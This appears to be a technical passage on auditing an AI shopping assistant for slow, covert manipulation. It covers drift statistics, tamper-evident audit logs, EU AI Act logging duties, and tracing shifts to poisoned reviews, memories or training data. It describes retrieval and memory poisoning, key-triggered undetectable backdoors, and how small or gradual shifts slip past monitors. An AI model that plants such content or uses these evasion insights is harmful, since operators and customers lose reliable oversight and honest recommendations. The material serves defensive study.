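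Detecting a difference between two conditions takes more runs than ranking dissimilar questions. In simulations with five runs on each side, the standard test detected a "large" difference in the number of brands only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. The seller's shift is much smaller. On Żatuchin's scale, the size of a difference in a yes-or-no outcome is the gap between the two shares, so a "large" effect would mean A rising from 50% to 97%. For a rise from 50% to 55% to equal three standard errors, an auditor needs about 1,800 answers before the change and 1,800 after it.

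These audits also commonly cover political stance, and two of the three outside datasets contain political tests. In one, researchers gave ChatGPT the 62 questions of the Political Compass 100 times under each of several personas. Żatuchin compared the earlier and later rounds and found signs of drift in 17 questions under the default persona and 25 under a moderate one, but in at most one under each radical persona. In the other, 24 models each took 11 political tests ten times. One model's scores varied so much that an average of five runs would have had a reliability of 0.07. Both datasets are finished collections, so they can't show whether a model's political stance changed over many months. Cost is one obstacle to longer projects. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

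### Wording and graders

The questions customers ask can affect A's share as much as an attack does. Suppose the assistant names A in 40% of answers when customers ask for the quieter vacuum cleaner and in 60% when they ask for the more powerful one. If the two questions are equally common, A's overall share is 50%. If questions about noise fall to 40% of the total, A's share rises to 52% even though the assistant hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this false alarm by tracking each type of question separately or repeating a fixed set of questions.

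A fixed set has the opposite problem of measuring only the wordings it contains. If A's share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of eight points, an average over 20 wordings can be off by about 1.8 points, however often the operator repeats them. Most of this error cancels out when the operator compares the same 20 wordings on two dates, but the attack may still affect other wordings more. The test must also use the live system prompt, since a preference can almost disappear without it, as the preference for wolves did in the experiment by Nief and colleagues.

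A person, or more often a program, then has to decide which product each answer recommends. One of the brand counts that Żatuchin corrected came from searching for names in lower-case letters anywhere in the text. That search found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, compared with 437 after the correction, presumably because words such as "they" and "money" contain its name.

A constant grading error has a limited effect on a drift monitor. If a grader mislabels 5% of B answers as A and 5% of A answers as B, a rise in A's true share from 50% to 55% is measured as a rise from 50% to 54.5%. An error that changes over time is worse because it can look like drift. If an update to the grader makes it mislabel 9% of B answers instead of 5%, A's measured share rises from 50% to 52% even though the answers haven't changed. Many graders are language models behind an API, so they can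 change without warning. The operator can guard against this by rescoring some of the stored January answers with the current grader.

A change in style can distort scores even when the grader stays the same. Chishti and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the proportion of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues suggested that this may be partly because the newer version added text around the code, which the test counted as a failure.

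### Tracking many measures at once

An operator who doesn't know what the attacker wants will track many measures, and each one adds false alarms. Testing 200 measures once a week at the 5% significance level produces about ten false alarms a week.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a measure raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to at most 5%. For a normally distributed measure, this raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.66, so the operator needs (3.66/1.96)², or about 3.5, times as many answers for a given shift to reach it. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they combined tests on three sets of prompts, requiring a significance level of 0.01/3 for each.

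The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The operator ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and so on. The operator then finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that measure and every measure ranked before it. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0007, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first measure, while this procedure flags all three. In return, the operator accepts that up to 5% of the flagged measures will be false alarms on average. That limit holds if the measures are independent or tend to move together in certain ways. The procedure makes it easier to catch an attack that slightly shifts several related measures.

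No correction helps if the individual p-values are wrong. One of the political datasets includes 180 combinations of persona and politically neutral question, which serve as a control. One of Żatuchin's drift tests flagged 142 of them, while a different test on the same answers flagged none. The faulty test's uncertainty estimate was based on too little information, so trivial differences came out as significant. An operator can catch such mistakes by first running the whole monitor on a period with no known changes.

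### Questions nobody asks

A repeated-query audit can reveal a shift only in answers to the questions it contains. If the seller's campaign affects only questions about pet hair and the test set has none, the measured share will stay at 50% indefinitely.

An overall average can hide a shift even when the test set does include the affected questions. Suppose A's share rises by five points on a tenth of the questions. The overall share then rises by only 0.5 points, and it takes 90,000 answers to put that at three standard errors. If the operator looks at each topic separately, 9,000 answers are enough, because 900 of them are about the right topic. (Ten topics also mean ten tests, so the alarm line has to rise a little.)

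For this reason, Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping tests by what could go wrong in the operator's application. They tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed largely stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required a strict data format often failed in new ways. The study is too small to show how common such differences are. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and cannot tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what the model will be asked to do.

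Testing a random sample of customers' questions gives a rough guarantee about common questions, but not about rare ones. If a shift affects one question in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no affected questions. Even if the sample includes one or two, the operator would have to repeat each of them hundreds of times to detect a five-point shift.

Tests for any change in output depend less on the choice of questions. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. An operator could use such a test as a small first check and run the larger audit when the test detects a change. But the test relies on side effects of ordinary training, and an attacker who controls the training might be able to avoid them.

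### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can build a backdoored version of any classifier that no efficient tester can tell from the original by querying it. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the attacker's secret key.

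The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The trainer adds a check to the classifier that changes its answer if fine details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of the input. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly like the original. The attacker can slightly alter any input to include a signature. A tester without the key would have to forge one to see any difference, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts with common key lengths.

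The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can only query the model, since someone who could read its internals might notice the added check. A separate result in the paper covers testers who can see all the weights, but it applies only to particular, much simpler training methods and depends on stronger assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Neither result shows that an outsider can plant such a backdoor by writing reviews, because in both cases the attacker does the training.

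The theorem also doesn't apply to an untriggered shift. The backdoor stays hidden because the two models agree on every input that the tester can find. The seller of A wants to influence customers who ask ordinary questions, and the operator can ask the same ones. Only random variation hides the shift, and the operator can reduce its effect by collecting more answers. If the seller halves the shift, the operator needs four times as many answers to detect it, whereas each extra bit of security doubles the work of forging a signature.

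An attacker could try to combine the two by making the assistant favour A only when a customer mentions, say, a small flat with wooden floors. This trigger doesn't need a secret key, and real customers will use the phrase, so an operator may find it by taking test questions from their conversations. Asking the same 20 questions every time will not reveal it.

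## What audit logs must record

A drift monitor can show that A's share has risen from 50% to 52%, but not why. To investigate, the operator needs an *audit log*, a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, versions and changes. The operator can use it to estimate when the share began to rise and look up what else changed around that time.

An operator can't precisely date a small shift from the answers alone. With 400 answers a day and many months of data before and after a sudden two-point shift, the best estimate of when it began has a standard error of about eight days. The error is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size, so for a 0.2-point shift it is more than two years. To investigate a shift that small, the operator has to start from a list of everything that changed, and will probably not find a cause that is missing from the list.

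### Replaying one answer

Suppose that in October the operator wants to know why the assistant recommended A to a particular customer on 14 March. The obvious test is to ask the same question under the same conditions, which requires these records:

| Record | Why the current version is not enough |
|---|---|
| The question and the conversation before it | A small change in wording can change which product the assistant prefers |
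| The model's name and version, and the time | The provider may have changed the model without changing its name |
| The full system prompt and search rules | A version number is useless if someone has overwritten the old text |
| The retrieved documents as they read that day | The seller can edit or delete a review once it has had its effect |
| The memory entries used, with the author of each | The assistant may since have merged or rewritten its notes |
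| The temperature and other sampling settings | A lower temperature exaggerates a small preference |
| Approvals of changes | The current settings don't show who changed them, or when |

The model version is often the hardest of these to get. Chishti and colleagues recommend logging a model identifier and a timestamp with every test, but say that providers rarely reveal exact versions. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, the difference could also have been chance. An operator can partly fill this gap by running a log-probability test every day and saving the results. If the readings from 13 and 15 March match, the model probably didn't change in between.

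The operator can store each version of a retrieved document once and refer to it in the record of every answer that used it. The record should also list the documents that narrowly missed selection, because a campaign can work by pushing reviews of B out of the search results.

Audit logs must record memory in more detail because an assistant rewrites its own notes. Lin and colleagues propose that each memory entry include its source, a list of who may read it, a version number and its provenance, a trail back through every summary or merger to the event that created it. The trail lets an investigator tell whether a note such as "prefers A" came from the customer or from a web page.

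An audit log may need more than a complete copy of the text. In the R²ECAP experiment described by Lin and colleagues, a model that reused its saved internal state sometimes made different decisions from one that recomputed the state from the same visible text. If an assistant saves such states, the log must also record which inputs and model produced them.

A single replay may give a different answer by chance, so the operator should repeat the replay several hundred times, then change one part of the setup at a time to look for the cause of the shift. If the provider has since retired the March model, the operator can only compare records.

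### Records of decisions and of training

An approval record should contain the exact difference between the old and new settings, the reason for the change, who proposed and approved it, and when it took effect. (xAI's later publication of Grok's system prompts gave outsiders a small part of such a record.)

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, so the paper proposes also keeping a minimum record of interactions between people and the AI system. For example, a technical log would show that the employee reset A's baseline to 53%, but an investigator would also need to know whether the employee had seen the total rise since January or only the latest step.

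The operator or developer should record where each training document came from, when they collected it, and which version of each filter accepted it. A web address is not enough, because the page may have changed since. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run, so that someone can trace a model back to its training data. If the developer trains on users' ratings, they should also record the account and time for each rating. Without these, an investigator would have little to distinguish an attacker's votes, like those in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, from everyone else's.

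### Grouping harmless records

To find related records, the operator can group them by account, network address, source or time. For example, it is suspicious if thirty of the accounts behind 200 favourable reviews were opened in the same week.

The same approach works for agent memory. One customer's note calling a company trustworthy means little, but five thousand customers' notes that all trace back to the same web page suggest a campaign like the ones Microsoft found. If every note has a source field, the operator can count how many came from the same page without reading them.

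Every search for patterns also finds coincidences. Suppose product A receives 200 new reviews, and honest reviewers opened their accounts evenly over the past 250 weeks. An average of 0.8 reviewers would then have opened their accounts in any given week, and only about one product in 2,000 would have a week with eight or more by chance. A shop with 20,000 products and 200 new reviews for each would still get about ten false matches. If the operator searched five such characteristics, there would be about fifty.

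Requiring eleven matching accounts instead of eight reduces false matches to about one in every forty searches of the whole shop. But a seller who uses no more than ten accounts from any one week then goes undetected.

Genuine customers also open accounts in clusters. If a holiday promotion brought in 5% of all customers in one week, about ten of the 200 honest reviewers would have opened their accounts that week. Students in the same residence may share a network address. The operator should compare each cluster with the pattern among all customers, and treat a shared week or address as a reason to look more closely rather than to delete anyone's review.

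### Tamper evidence with three entries

An insider who tilts the system prompt towards A may also be able to edit the log. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable, though it can't prevent it. The basic tool is a *hash function*, written here as H, which turns any record into a short code of fixed length. Changing even one character of the record gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly find two records with the same code.

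Suppose the log has three entries:

1. On 1 March, a new model went live.
2. On 10 March, employee 17 edited the system prompt.
3. On 12 March, 40 new reviews entered the search index.

In a *hash chain*, each code depends on the one before it:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

On 12 March, the operator sends h₃ to an outside auditor. If employee 17 later changes entry 2 to blame employee 23, h₂ and h₃ both change. Employee 17 can recompute the chain to make it look consistent, but the new h₃ won't match the auditor's copy. If nobody outside holds a copy, the chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the log.

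Hash chains are slow to check. To verify entry 2 against h₃, the auditor needs h₁, entry 2 and every entry after it. In a log of a million entries, checking a random entry requires hashing half a million later entries on average.

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes in pairs instead:

- a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3)
- d = H(a, b)
- root = H(d, c)

The auditor keeps only the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the hashes a and c. The auditor computes b from the entry, d from a and b, and the root from d and c, then compares the result with the stored root. For a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes Trillian, a working log system built on such trees.

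An auditor can also use the tree to check that nobody changed earlier entries as the log grew. When the log had only two entries, its root was d. After the third is added, the operator gives the auditor c, and the auditor checks that H(d, c) equals the new root. If it does, the first two entries are unchanged.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each log would look consistent on its own, so the people who hold roots have to compare them.

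### Entries that are false or missing

A Merkle tree can show whether a log entry has changed since it was recorded, but not whether the entry was true. If an employee falsely logs a prompt edit as "spelling corrections", that description will still pass verification. The tree also can't show that an event was never recorded.

The operator can make entries harder to omit by having the system depend on the log. For example, the assistant could load a system prompt only if the log already contains its hash and an approval. Anyone making an unlogged change would then also have to alter the loading software. Independent tests help too, since a jump in log-probability readings on a day with no recorded change suggests a missing entry.

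Several recent designs for agent memory try to make the entries themselves more reliable. Lin and colleagues describe three from 2026:

- MemLineage keeps signed records of how each memory arose and uses them to decide whether the agent may take a sensitive action.
- TMA-NM ties a memory's authority to its authenticated origin, so that a claim doesn't become more trusted when a summary or a reliable tool repeats it.
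- Proof-of-Execution Memory lets an agent skip a completed check only if a trusted part of the system has written a receipt for it.

These designs have limits that matter for slow attacks. MemLineage's guarantee holds only if each important link between memories stays above a threshold of influence, so an attacker who spreads a small influence over many notes might stay below that threshold. TMA-NM works only if the system labels origins correctly.

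### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and some AI in regulated products. Someone could shift a hiring tool's ranking of job applicants as slowly as an assistant's vacuum cleaner recommendations, but the Act requires logs only for the hiring tool.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

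Article 12 gives a specific list only for remote biometric identification, such as public face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or memory. A company could argue that a fairly sparse log is enough, though monitoring an assistant would be hard without knowing what it had read.

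The Act as adopted in 2024 sets the same retention rule for providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name (Article 19), and deployers, which use it (Article 26). Both must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

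Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A slow attack could shift a hiring tool's rankings through the documents it retrieves without ending the tool's exemption, because its design has probably not changed.

### Six months of logs and a year-long attack

Six months of logs is enough for shifts that the operator detects quickly. The two-point shift takes about 15 days to detect, so the log still contains more than five months of records from before the attack. The operator should then suspend deletion to keep those records through the investigation.

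A slow ramp is harder to reconstruct. Suppose the seller raises A's share steadily from 50% to 55% over a year, and the operator investigates on the last day with a log that covers only the last six months. Between the log's first 30 days and its last 30, A's share rises by about 2.1 points, or 3.2 standard errors. Comparing the last 30 days with the month before the attack would have shown a rise of 4.8 points, or 7.4 standard errors. The operator can still see a rise, but would underestimate it by more than half and might look for a cause in the middle of the year instead of at the start. The records of who posted reviews in the first six months are also gone.

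If a shift is small and sudden, the log may show no change. Suppose A's share moves to 50.2% on 1 January. The alarm comes after about 299 days, in late October. By then the log goes back only to late April, so every answer in it comes from after the shift.

The retention period must suit the system's purpose, and six months is only the legal minimum. A provider concerned about slow attacks has good reason to keep at least some records longer.

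### Keeping less about customers for longer

Storage is not the main obstacle. If a shop answers 400 questions a day about each of 10,000 product pairs, it produces four million answers daily. At 20 kilobytes per record, a year of logs takes up about 29 terabytes, which would cost roughly $600 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Storing each document version only once might cut the size by a factor of ten.

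Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs. A customer who asks for a vacuum cleaner may mention a child's asthma, and a year of such conversations is a valuable target for thieves. Under the 2026 regulation, EU data-protection law continues to apply, and it lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires.

The regulation allows companies to process especially sensitive data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Other data must be inadequate for the task, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For systems that are not high-risk, the exception covers only biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. A preference for one vacuum cleaner is unlikely to qualify.

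The operator can avoid much of the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Daily counts of A and B answers contain no conversations, so the operator can keep them for years to preserve the original baseline. Old prompts, approvals and product documents also contain relatively little about customers. With these and the old model, the operator can recreate January's setup and test it with new questions, without keeping what customers wrote that month. But later examining a topic that the counts don't separate, such as pet hair, requires at least a sample of the original conversations.

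Customers can also ask a company to erase their data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change unnoticed. One solution is to store each record elsewhere and put only its hash in the tree. The operator can then delete the record and still verify the tree. The hash should be computed from the record and a random number, which the operator deletes along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess a short record and check the guess against its hash.

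Deletion is more complicated when an assistant has summarised the data. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which sources the assistant had access to when it wrote each memory. Deleting a source makes every memory that depended on it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the assistant had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. More precise provenance records therefore let the operator delete one customer's remark without losing most of the assistant's memories.

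The links between reviews and accounts are the hardest records to replace, because grouping depends on them. The operator can swap each account name for a code produced with a secret key, so that the same account always gets the same code. This hides names from most employees, but the codes are still personal data for anyone who holds the key. Changing the key every six months and destroying the old one would protect customers better, but the seller's accounts would get new codes halfway through the year, and his campaign would look like two smaller, unrelated ones.

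## Tracing a shift to the component or data behind it

An audit log records what changed before A's share rose. Usually several things changed, and some were unrelated. *Causal attribution* means working out which changes caused the rise. This depends on a counterfactual, namely whether the share would have risen without a particular component or document. The operator can test this by undoing just one change and asking the system the old questions again.

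### Swapping components back

Suppose A's share was 50% in January and is 57% in October. In the meantime the shop has changed the model, the system prompt, the document index and the assistant's memory. The operator kept January's version of each, so they replay the questions on October's system and restore one component at a time. These results are invented:

| Setup | A's share | Change |
|---|---|---|
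| October's system | 57% | |
| with January's model | 56% | −1 |
| with January's system prompt | 51% | −6 |
| with January's documents | 51% | −6 |
| with January's memory | 57% | 0 |

The changes add up to 13 points, but the share rose by only seven, so the prompt and the documents can't each account for six. In this example, an employee told the assistant in June to favour quiet machines, and over the summer 200 reviews arrived that praise A for being quiet. The instruction and the reviews affected the share only in combination.

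Starting from January's system and adding October's components one at a time is just as misleading. The share stays at 50% with the new prompt alone and at 50% with the new documents alone, so both look harmless. It rises to 56% only when the operator tests the two together.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the credit for such joint effects. The operator switches the components from January's version to October's one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. In half of the orders the prompt comes before the documents and adds nothing, and in the other half it comes after them and adds six points. Its value is therefore three points. The documents also get three, the model gets one and the memory gets none, which makes seven. For n components, the value of component i is

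φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ],

where the sum runs over every set R of the other components, |R| is the number of components in the set, and v(R) is A's share when exactly those components are the October versions.

Four components have 16 combinations, so the operator can test them all. Each combination needs 1,250 answers, or 20,000 in total, for a six-point effect to equal three standard errors. The model's one-point effect would need 45,000 answers per combination, or 720,000 in total, to meet the same threshold.

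An equal split of the credit is only a convention, and the Shapley value gives the operator no basis for choosing whether to restore the prompt or the documents. The more useful finding is that the six-point shift requires both changes, so restoring either one would remove all of it.

Some swaps also don't undo every effect of a change. If the assistant stored notes about the new reviews, those notes remain when the operator restores January's documents. The operator has to remove them too, which is possible only if the memory records include each note's source. If the provider has withdrawn January's model, the operator can restore everything else and measure the shift that remains. Here the share would be 51%, so one percentage point of the shift would come from the model or an unrecorded change.

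### Removing one document at a time

Once the swaps point to the documents, the operator can look for the ones behind the shift. In the simplest method, *leave-one-out*, the operator removes one text from the model's input, asks the question again and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. With fifty texts, this takes fifty extra runs for each answer.

Measuring each text's influence by removing it goes wrong when several texts support the same answer. For example, a simple assistant might read five reviews and recommend whichever product most of them favour. If three favour A, removing any one of them leaves a tie, so A's probability drops from 100% to 50% and each of those three seems to be worth 50 percentage points. If four favour A, removing one changes nothing, so all four score zero, although together they decided the answer.

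Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured how much this matters. For each question, they planted five texts in a database of Wikipedia passages, and each text could generally produce a chosen false answer by itself. A small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then answered from 50 retrieved texts. The researchers compared several ways of finding the planted ones:

| Method | Planted texts found | Seconds per answer |
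|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 33 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 |
| Giving the model each text alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| Shapley value, estimated from ten random orders | 82% | 152 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 |

Giving the model each text alone worked nearly as well as TracLLM and was about 80 times faster, but the test favored this method because one planted text was enough to produce the answer. It would miss two reviews that affect the answer only when the model reads both. For example, one might mention that product A has a certain motor and the other that this motor outlasts all its rivals, without either recommending A.

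Asking the model to cite its sources works badly when the planted text contains instructions to the model. In one of the researchers' tests with such instructions, the model's citations identified only 17% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 77%.

TracLLM divides the texts into groups and estimates a Shapley value for each. It keeps the groups with the highest values, halves them, and repeats until each remaining group is a single text. It averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions because a text that matters only in combination with another adds nothing in many of the orders in which the groups are added, and a full average would hide its effect.

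Wang and colleagues proved that this search finds every responsible text when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, or when all of them are necessary. In both cases, the search must keep at least as many groups as there are responsible texts. Product reviews usually fit neither case, since each one shifts the probability a little.

Tracing is also slow for routine use. *AttnTrace* (2025) criticises TracLLM for taking hundreds of seconds per answer on long inputs. Even at 144 seconds each, tracing a day's 400 answers about one pair of products would take 16 hours.

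In a slow attack, it is unclear which answer to trace. When Google's AI summaries advised adding glue to pizza sauce, the answer was plainly wrong, and a single Reddit joke explained it. "Buy A", however, is an acceptable answer. If A's share of recommendations has risen from 50% to 55%, about 50 of every 55 customers who hear "Buy A" would have heard it anyway. An investigator who traces one of these answers at random will therefore find an innocent explanation about ten times out of eleven.

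### Searching the whole database

Deleting the planted texts that the model read may not end the attack, because the search step replaces them with the next-best matches, which may also be planted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a system called RAGForensics that keeps searching. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

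1. Retrieve the five texts that best match the question.
2. Ask a language model whether each text encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the texts it flags and retrieve again.
4. Stop when five texts have passed.

The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks on each of three databases with millions of texts. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts it examined. It remained accurate when the attackers planted 40 texts per question instead of five, and when they added a sentence to each planted text claiming that the text supported the correct answer.

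These results depend on the answer being false. Few honest texts support a false answer, so nearly every text that does is suspicious. But if the operator reports "A" as the wrong answer, the model in step 2 would probably flag every honest review that prefers A, because those reviews encourage that answer. If the shop removed them all, its assistant would hardly ever recommend A.

RAGForensics also includes a check for mistakes that no attacker caused. After removing the flagged texts, the operator asks the question again, and if the answer is still wrong, the fault probably lies in the model. This check, too, assumes a clear error, but an assistant with no planted reviews would still name A half the time.

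Many of the same researchers later built RAGOrigin, partly because they found that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a planted text and the answer. RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), first narrows the search to a few dozen texts. It ranks the texts in the database by similarity to the question and feeds them to the model in batches, best matches first, until at least half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer.

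Each remaining text then gets a score that averages three measures: its similarity to the question according to the search system, how well a small open model can predict the question given the text, and the probability the same model assigns to the wrong answer given the text. A clustering algorithm divides the texts into two groups by score, and the operator treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

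The researchers tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, and report that it identified planted texts accurately throughout. But an algorithm set to make two groups will also split honest reviews in two, so the operator must already have good reason to think an attack took place.

Sometimes only part of a document causes the shift. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method that traces an answer to a retrieved passage and then to the characters in it that best explain the answer. This would help if someone had added one sentence about A to a long, otherwise reliable buying guide, since the operator could hide that sentence and keep the rest.

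### Tracing memories

The same removal test works on an agent's memory, though each replay may involve a whole sequence of actions. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried it in *MemAudit* on a case close to the running example. Their agent shopped in a simulated web store, and planted memories steered it towards one company's product when a user wanted a toothbrush. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the purchase, which happened in 80% to 83% of attempts across three models from 2024.

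After collecting the bad purchases, the researchers removed one memory at a time, replayed each purchase and recorded whether it still happened. When they deleted the memories that scored highest on this test, the attack still succeeded 46% to 48% of the time. They then added a second score for how much each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. Deleting memories by a weighted average of the two scores reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

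That result depended on the weighting. With 60% of the weight on the removal test, the combined method stopped the attack completely. At 40% or 80%, the attack still succeeded in 29% to 40% of cases. An operator facing a new attack would not know the best weight.

The method also worked when planted memories made up 15% of the store, but at 24% the attack succeeded as often as before. With that many, removing one planted memory left others that had the same effect, and they agreed with one another, so they no longer looked out of place. A slow attacker's notes may blend in at a much lower share, because they can agree with honest notes from customers who like A.

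*DriftGuard* aims to catch a harmful memory before the agent acts on it. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious by the usual measures, such as odd wording. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only replaying the booking without that address shows which memory matters, but doing this for every memory takes too long while the customer waits.

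The designers therefore do the replays in advance and use them to train a model that predicts the results. They save the agent's state just before it acts and continue from there twice with the same random seed, once with the original memories and once with one memory neutralised. A language model neutralises the memory by rewriting it to remove any suspicious instruction but keep the useful facts.

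The researchers record whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They repeat each comparison three times and keep the majority result. They then train a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these outcomes from information available before the agent acts. In use, the model scores each retrieved memory, and the system neutralises any memory whose score is too high. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replays would take about 20 times as long.

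When set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful ones on three benchmarks with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The best alternative, showing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a few examples and asking it to rank the memories, caught 53%, 56% and 40%.

Even so, many of DriftGuard's alarms would be false. On the hardest benchmark, where only about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful, it would correctly flag about 23 of every 1,000 memories and wrongly flag about 96. Rewriting a harmless memory does less damage than deleting it, which may be why the system still performed well as a defence. In one set of tests, it reduced the success of an openly worded attack from 47% to 5%, and the agent completed more of its legitimate tasks.

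The DriftGuard paper acknowledges that testing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. The majority vote would also hide small effects. Suppose a planted note raises the chance that the assistant picks A from 50% to 52%. If the shared random seed removes all other variation, the two runs differ in only 2% of comparisons. The chance that at least two out of three comparisons differ is then about one in 840, so the note would almost always enter the training data labeled as harmless.

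### When each item contributes very little

The seller's reviews pose the same problem. The pool has 1,111 reviews, including the seller's 111. If an assistant recommends each product in proportion to its number of reviews, removing one of the seller's reviews lowers A's 55% share of recommendations by 0.04 percentage points. To confirm such a small drop at three standard errors, the operator would need about 27 million answers with the review and as many without it.

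Removing all 111 reviews lowers the share by five points, which can be confirmed with 1,800 answers generated with the reviews and 1,800 without them. Operators can therefore test reviews in groups even when testing them one at a time isn't feasible, provided they know which reviews belong together. They can try grouping reviews from accounts opened in the same week or from the same network address. Testing 50 such groups requires about 90,000 answers and a somewhat stricter alarm threshold to allow for the number of tests.

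*MemPoison* (2026) does something similar for memory. Its audit treats attack fragments that only work together as one unit. It compares the record of what the system agreed to store, the memories the system retrieved for each answer, and replays without the fragments. This shows whether a defence blocked the fragments, kept them out of the answer later, or left them in but neutralised them. However, the researchers had planted the fragments themselves, so they knew which ones to remove.

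Group removal also can't distinguish the seller's reviews from honest ones, because removing 111 honest reviews that favour A would also lower the share to 50%. The comparison is informative only if the operator picked the group for a reason unrelated to its opinion of A. Removing 111 reviews at random would leave the share at about 55%. A five-point drop after removing one week's accounts therefore means that those accounts lean heavily towards A and that their reviews have changed what customers hear, but it doesn't show whether anyone arranged this.

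### Estimating the influence of training examples

If the swaps had pointed to the new model instead, the direct test would be to retrain it without the suspect pages. Retraining a large model for each suspect is far too expensive, so *influence functions* estimate the result without retraining.

Training chooses weights θ that minimise the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, n the number of examples, and f(θ) the output of interest, such as the probability of recommending A. Removing z changes that output by approximately

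Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. ∇L(z, θ) therefore describes how the example z affects the weights during training, and ∇f(θ) translates a change in the weights into a change in the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole dataset. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction, so dividing by H (multiplying by H⁻¹) reduces the example's estimated effect more in directions where the curve is steeper.

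A model with a single weight shows how this works. Let the weight p be the probability of recommending A, and train it on the 1,111 reviews, 611 of which favour A. The best value of p is 611/1,111, or 55%. For a review that favours A, the loss is −ln p and its gradient is −1/p, or −1.82. H is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4.04, and ∇f is 1. The formula gives

Δp ≈ (1/1,111) × (−1.82/4.04) ≈ −0.0004,

or a drop of 0.04 percentage points. Retraining without that review gives 610/1,110, which is a drop of the same size.

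When a developer investigating a slow attack adds up many such estimates, the total can be wrong. The estimates for the 111 planted reviews add up to 4.5 points, but removing them all lowers p by 5.0. The formula treats each review as if all the others were still there, but as reviews are removed, each one left has a larger share of the vote. The error here is only a tenth of the actual change, but it can be larger when examples interact more strongly.

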